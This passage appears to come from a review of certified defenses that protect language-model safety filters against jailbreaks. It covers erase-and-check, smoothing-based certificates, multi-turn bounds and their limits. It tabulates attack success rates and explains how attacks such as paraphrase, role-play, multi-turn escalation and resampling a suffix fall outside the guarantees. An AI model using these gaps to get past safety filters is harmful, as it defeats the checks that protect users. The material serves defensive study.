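| RandEC | 30% of remainders | over 90% | under 0.03 |
| GreedyEC | 9 rounds | over 94% | under 0.06 |
| GradEC | 100 rounds | 76% | under 0.4 |

GreedyEC does not depend on where the added tokens are. Nine rounds on a 40-token prompt take about 324 checks. In the tests, GreedyEC wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts.

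The original proof doesn't cover any of the three faster versions. A 30% sample includes the bare request only 30% of the time, so most of RandEC's detections must come from remainders close to it. An attacker who found a suffix that disguised all the other remainders could cut the detection rate to about 30%, then resend the prompt until it got through. The GCG suffixes in these tests targeted only the filter, so the results don't show how well the faster versions would resist an attack designed for them.

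### Attacks that do more than add tokens

The proof applies only if the harmful request appears intact in the prompt, with at most d tokens added. Paraphrasing the request or putting it in code or cipher replaces its original words, so deleting tokens cannot recover them. A role-play prompt may spread the request through a story, or quote it in full but surround it with hundreds of extra tokens. When an attacker splits a request over several conversation turns, no single message contains it.

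Most known attacks fall into these groups. Of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues compare, 23 work on the whole prompt, 8 on individual tokens and 3 on both. The proof also doesn't cover two of the eight token-level attacks, because they belong to a family that reorders or otherwise edits the request's own text.

The defense can still stop such attacks, because a paraphrase is itself a harmful request and the filter may flag it. If it does, the guarantee also covers that paraphrase with up to d tokens added. But the theorem does not establish which paraphrases the filter will flag, and an attacker can try many.

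*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) independently tested erase-and-check with d = 20 and Llama Guard as the judge, reusing attacks prepared for the undefended models. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna in percent. AIM is a popular handwritten role-play template, and the random-search attack combines another template with an optimized suffix.

| Attack | No defense | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-check |
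|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| PAIR | 69 | 55 | 69 | 0 |
| AIM | 90 | 73 | 90 | 1 |
| Random search | 89 | 68 | 88 | 24 |

They called erase-and-check the most solid of the defenses. It did not raise the refusal rate much on 100 harmless requests about the same subjects as the harmful ones, which is a harder test than the ChatGPT prompts. But it did worse than both SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter against GCG, the attack that best fits its proof. If the GCG suffixes were within the 20-token limit, one of the shortened prompts in each case was the request without its suffix, so the 17% of attacks that succeeded must have used requests that the check would have passed anyway. The proof does not cover the defense's success against PAIR and AIM. The study did not test Llama Guard alone, so it is unclear how much the deletions contributed.

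*Breaking the Assumptions* reports much worse results on semantic attacks, using prompts that averaged about 400 tokens. The attacks succeeded 13.2% of the time on average with erase-and-check and 13.3% without a defense, whether the method deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The paper explains that the harmful meaning runs through the whole text, so shortening it never exposes a plain request. This explanation is sound, but the numbers are harder to trust. On one model, attack success rose from 0% to 11%, although a defense that can only block prompts should not make any attack succeed. The study also counts 91 jailbreaks as missed even though every shortened version was unsafe and a single flag should have been enough to block them. The version tested therefore seems to differ from the published method.

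Kumar and colleagues suggest future work on certificates that still hold when an attacker changes the harmful request itself. Later certificates have covered replaced tokens and multi-turn conversations.

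## Certificates that cover every attack within a radius

Erase-and-check works only if the harmful request appears intact, with extra tokens added. Later certificates cover substitutions, where the attacker replaces tokens anywhere in the prompt, including the request itself. Like SmoothLLM, they use randomized smoothing, but their proofs don't rely on its assumption that attacks are fragile. Most of these certificates protect a safety filter.

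### The token-deletion bound

Suppose a harmful prompt has n tokens. The defense makes many copies of it and shows the filter only k randomly chosen tokens from each. If the filter flags more than half of the copies, the defense treats the prompt as harmful. Let pA be the probability that the filter flags a single copy.

An attacker now replaces r tokens. If all of them are hidden in a copy, the filter sees exactly what it would have seen before the attack, so its verdict on that copy stays the same. Of the C(n, k) ways to choose the visible tokens, C(n − r, k) avoid every replaced token. The probability that at least one replaced token is visible is therefore

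Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

In the worst case, the filter had flagged all of these copies and now passes them all. The probability of a flag then falls by Δ, so the verdict cannot change as long as

pA − Δ > 1/2

In *CluCERT* (2025), Wang, Jin and colleagues credit this bound to Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, who developed it in 2020 for images with randomly removed pixels.

Take a prompt of 100 tokens and a filter with pA = 0.95, so that Δ has to stay below 0.45. If the filter sees 10 tokens, five substitutions give Δ = 0.416, which leaves 0.534. Six give Δ = 0.478, which leaves only 0.472. The certified radius is therefore 5. The same calculation for other values of k gives:

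| Tokens visible (of 100) | Substitutions covered |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 2 |
| 40 | 1 |
| 50 or more | 0 |

To cover 20 substitutions, the length of a typical GCG suffix, a certificate can show the filter at most two tokens. No filter could recognize most harmful requests from two tokens in a hundred, so pA would be far below 0.95. A better filter would hardly help, because even with pA = 1, a certificate that shows ten tokens would cover only six substitutions. Once half of the prompt is visible, a single replaced token appears in at least half of the copies, which is enough to remove the guaranteed majority.

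### The worst case as a knapsack problem

Chen and colleagues generalize this argument to other random alterations by framing it as a knapsack problem, where one chooses which items to pack when each has a weight and a value. Each item is an altered copy that the defense could produce. Its weight is the probability of producing it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability of producing it from the attacked prompt.

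We know only that the copies the filter flags have a total weight of pA. To find the worst case, the method adds copies in order of increasing value-to-weight ratio until their total weight reaches pA. This gives the smallest possible total value, which is the lowest flag rate that any filter with the same pA could have on the attacked prompt.

If the defense masks each token independently with probability β, there are only two groups of copies. The attacked prompt cannot produce a copy that shows one of the original tokens the attacker replaced, so these copies have a value of zero. Their total weight is 1 − β^r. All other copies are equally likely from either prompt. The worst-case filter spends its flags on the first group, which leaves

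guaranteed flag rate = pA − (1 − β^r)

This is the token-deletion bound with Δ = 1 − β^r. The knapsack method also handles defenses that swap in random tokens or characters, and for Gaussian noise it gives the same result that Cohen and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues prove that no stronger guarantee is possible from pA alone, so a larger radius requires more information about the filter.

They tested four language models as filters on 50 AdvBench requests, altering 10% of the tokens or characters on average. They used a million copies of each request to estimate pA. The average certified radii were:

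| Model used as filter | Masked tokens | Random tokens | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| Llama 2 | 1.92 | 1.86 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 | 3.84 |

The last column is measured in characters and uses the same kind of alteration as SmoothLLM. Its certificate applies to a filter run on the altered prompts, whereas SmoothLLM takes a vote over the model's answers.

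The wording of a request limits how large these radii should be. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target, replacing those two tokens can make it harmless, so a filter with a certified radius of 2 would have to flag some harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues judged how many tokens an attacker could replace in each request without any risk of making it harmless, and the average was 2.12. By that estimate, GPT-4o's radius of 2.02 is close to the largest a filter should have on short requests. Longer prompts leave more room for improvement. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.60 tokens, but the best radius for Llama 3 was only 6.84.

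### Suffixes and the flagging threshold

Counting substitutions does not directly cover attacks that add a suffix, because the suffix makes the prompt longer. Chen and colleagues therefore define a separate suffix setting. They keep the first 10 tokens of the request fixed, add 20 repetitions of a padding string at the end, and randomly alter tokens after the fixed part. The attacker can replace tokens anywhere after the fixed part. With 25% of tokens altered, the Llama 3 filter's average certified radius was 6.41 for random tokens, 6.57 for masking, and 5.26 for random characters.

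An attacker who fills the padding with a 20-token suffix makes about three times as many substitutions as the certificate covers. The radius for characters falls even further short of real attacks, since the GCG suffixes in the original SmoothLLM experiments averaged 95 characters on Llama 2. More noise gives larger radii, and masking half of the region gives 12.35 tokens. If the defense masks the entire region, the radius becomes infinite, but the filter then checks only the first 10 tokens of the request. Chen and colleagues warn that such a radius can mislead, because even a short suffix may change what a request means.

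All of these radii depend on a low threshold for calling a prompt harmful. Chen and colleagues require only 0.0046% of copies to be flagged (46 in a million), rather than a majority. In a check on six of their configurations, raising the threshold to 10% or 50% reduced the average radius to zero. This follows from the formula, because when the defense masks 10% of tokens, a single replaced token is visible in 90% of copies, so the guaranteed flag rate is at most 10%.

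The threshold and the number of copies also limit the radius. Even if the filter flags all million copies, masking 10% of tokens can certify at most 4 substitutions, and masking 25% can certify at most 7. The 6.57 in the suffix setting is nearly the maximum for that amount of noise, so a better filter could not improve it much.

A low threshold is hard to use in a live system. Near the edge of the certified radius, the filter might flag only one copy in 20,000. An operator who ran 100 copies of each prompt would almost certainly see no flags and let the attack through. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. They say this gives no independent estimate of how often the filter would flag ordinary prompts.

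### Training a model to read incomplete prompts

Hiding much of a prompt also makes it harder to answer. The main attempt to reduce this problem is *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, by Zehua Cheng, Jianwei Yang and colleagues. Their defense always keeps the prompt's fixed structure, such as the developer's instructions and the markers around the user's message, and hides a random share of the other tokens. It hides them by stopping the model from attending to them, so the visible tokens keep their original positions. Language models usually perform poorly with such gaps, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on prompts with random parts hidden.

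With 70% of the tokens visible, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The defense did about equally well against AutoDAN and TAP, two automated attacks that produce more readable prompts. Benign utility was 94.1%, compared with 96.5% for the undefended model and 74.3% for SmoothLLM. It is unclear what these utility figures measure, because Cheng and colleagues say they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but another of their tables gives an MMLU score of 67.9% for the same setting.

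The threat model allows an attacker full access to the model, but the paper does not describe adapting any of the three attacks to the random hiding. The low success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an adaptive attack would succeed.

A more serious problem is that the reported certified radii are larger than the certificate can support. Cheng and colleagues report an average radius of 14.6 tokens for this setting and, in another table, a median of 8. But with 70% of the tokens visible, the token-deletion bound certifies no substitutions, because one replaced token appears in 70% of the copies. The condition in their theorem, as printed, is too weak. For two labels, it requires only that pA > Δ, which guarantees that some copies keep the right label but not that most do. Their own proof derives the stricter condition pA − Δ > 1/2. Even the printed condition would allow a radius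 of at most 7 with the 100,000 copies they used, which is below both reported figures.

Under the correct condition, showing 30% of the tokens could certify one substitution, and showing 10% could certify up to six. MMLU scores at those settings were 56.1% and 34.2%, while random guessing gives 25%. Training on incomplete prompts may be a good empirical defense, but the settings with good utility have no valid certificate.

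### Other recent certificates

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), combines random token selection with Gaussian noise. It adds the noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. The certificate depends on how many tokens an attacker changes and how far each one's embedding moves. This distinguishes small changes from large ones, but an attacker can still choose a replacement far from the original token. The method treats a suffix as a replacement for fixed-length padding.

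Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify a filter that processes images and text together. They tested it on 400 hateful memes whose image and caption were each harmless alone. The certified text radius was 3.07 tokens when the image could also change by a limited amount, and 3.26 tokens when the image stayed fixed. Allowing image changes therefore reduced the text radius only slightly, but the radius was small in both cases.

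CluCERT hides random words, fills the gaps with synonyms and keeps only the largest group of copies with similar meanings. Wang and colleagues report average radii of 1.58 words for judging sentiment, 3.51 for sorting news and 1.16 for math problems. Their bound multiplies Δ by a stability factor between 0 and 1. A factor below 1 increases the radius, but using one requires assuming that many copies keep their label even when they contain a word the attacker chose.

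*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that every turn of a conversation stays safe. If each turn is safe with probability 95%, the guarantee for ten turns is 60%. The paper's bounds for GPT-4o were 55% for five turns and 32% for ten, and its bound for Vicuna was 28% for five turns. These bounds assume that the attacker changes at most five characters of a reference message in each turn, so they don't cover attacks such as Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates.

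Even within those limits, the bounds are not fully proved, because they depend on a "persistence" rate that Liu and colleagues estimate from sampled conversations, which may not include the worst case. Persistence is the probability that a conversation stays safe and also keeps most of its distance from unsafe territory. It can't be higher than the probability of staying safe, yet their figures for Llama 2 are 0.79 for persistence and 0.78 for the worst-case probability of staying safe.

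### Stable verdicts and correct verdicts

Cullen and colleagues object to how researchers present certificates for classifiers in general. The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label, though papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An input that an attacker has already changed can also be certified, so a certificate can't show whether somebody has tampered with the input. They add that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search. They worry that the word "guarantee" will persuade users to neglect other protections, and call the likely result "security theater".

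Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, had already answered part of this objection. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most a distance ε, and the input that arrives has a certified radius of at least ε. The original input must lie within that radius, so the classifier gives both inputs the same label. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning for an attacker who stays within the limit. An input certified to at least ε can therefore have the wrong label only if the classifier also got the original wrong or the attacker exceeded the limit.

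Mangal and colleagues also prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the limit, for inputs from the same source as the test set. When every test prompt is known to be harmful, a stable "harmful" verdict is correct, so the objection about wrong labels does not affect the score.

Once the filter is in use, the operator doesn't know which incoming prompts are harmful, and a prompt certified as "safe" could be a successful jailbreak. There may be no original prompt to compare it with, because an attacker can write a new request instead of editing one that the filter catches. The proof by Mangal and colleagues assumes that inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart. That is reasonable for photographs and small changes in brightness, but replacing two or three words can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. The assumption therefore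 holds for text only when ε is very small.

### Use in practice

Mangal and colleagues think smoothing requires too much computation to run on every input in a live system. They favor networks trained so that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output, which makes the certificate quick to compute. Standard language models lack this property because their attention mechanism, which combines information across tokens, does not limit how much the output can change. Researchers have proposed modified versions of attention that do, but as of 2023 these had not outperformed older designs on images.

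Certificates could instead serve as an audit before release, as Liu and colleagues propose for their multi-turn bounds. Computing these bounds for an open model takes about two and a half hours on one data-center graphics processor. Such an audit could compare filters or show which kinds of conversation are weakest, without slowing users' requests.

Mangal and colleagues observed in 2023 that developers had not widely adopted certified defenses, and in 2025 Cullen and colleagues still described the research as far from ready for deployment. Cullen and colleagues call for openly audited code and for tests that show users the resources each method needs to run. Chen and colleagues recommend using certificates alongside red teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system), monitoring, access controls and human oversight. Their own certificates do not cover inserted or deleted tokens, and they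 apply only to the filter, so they do not guarantee that the complete system is safe.
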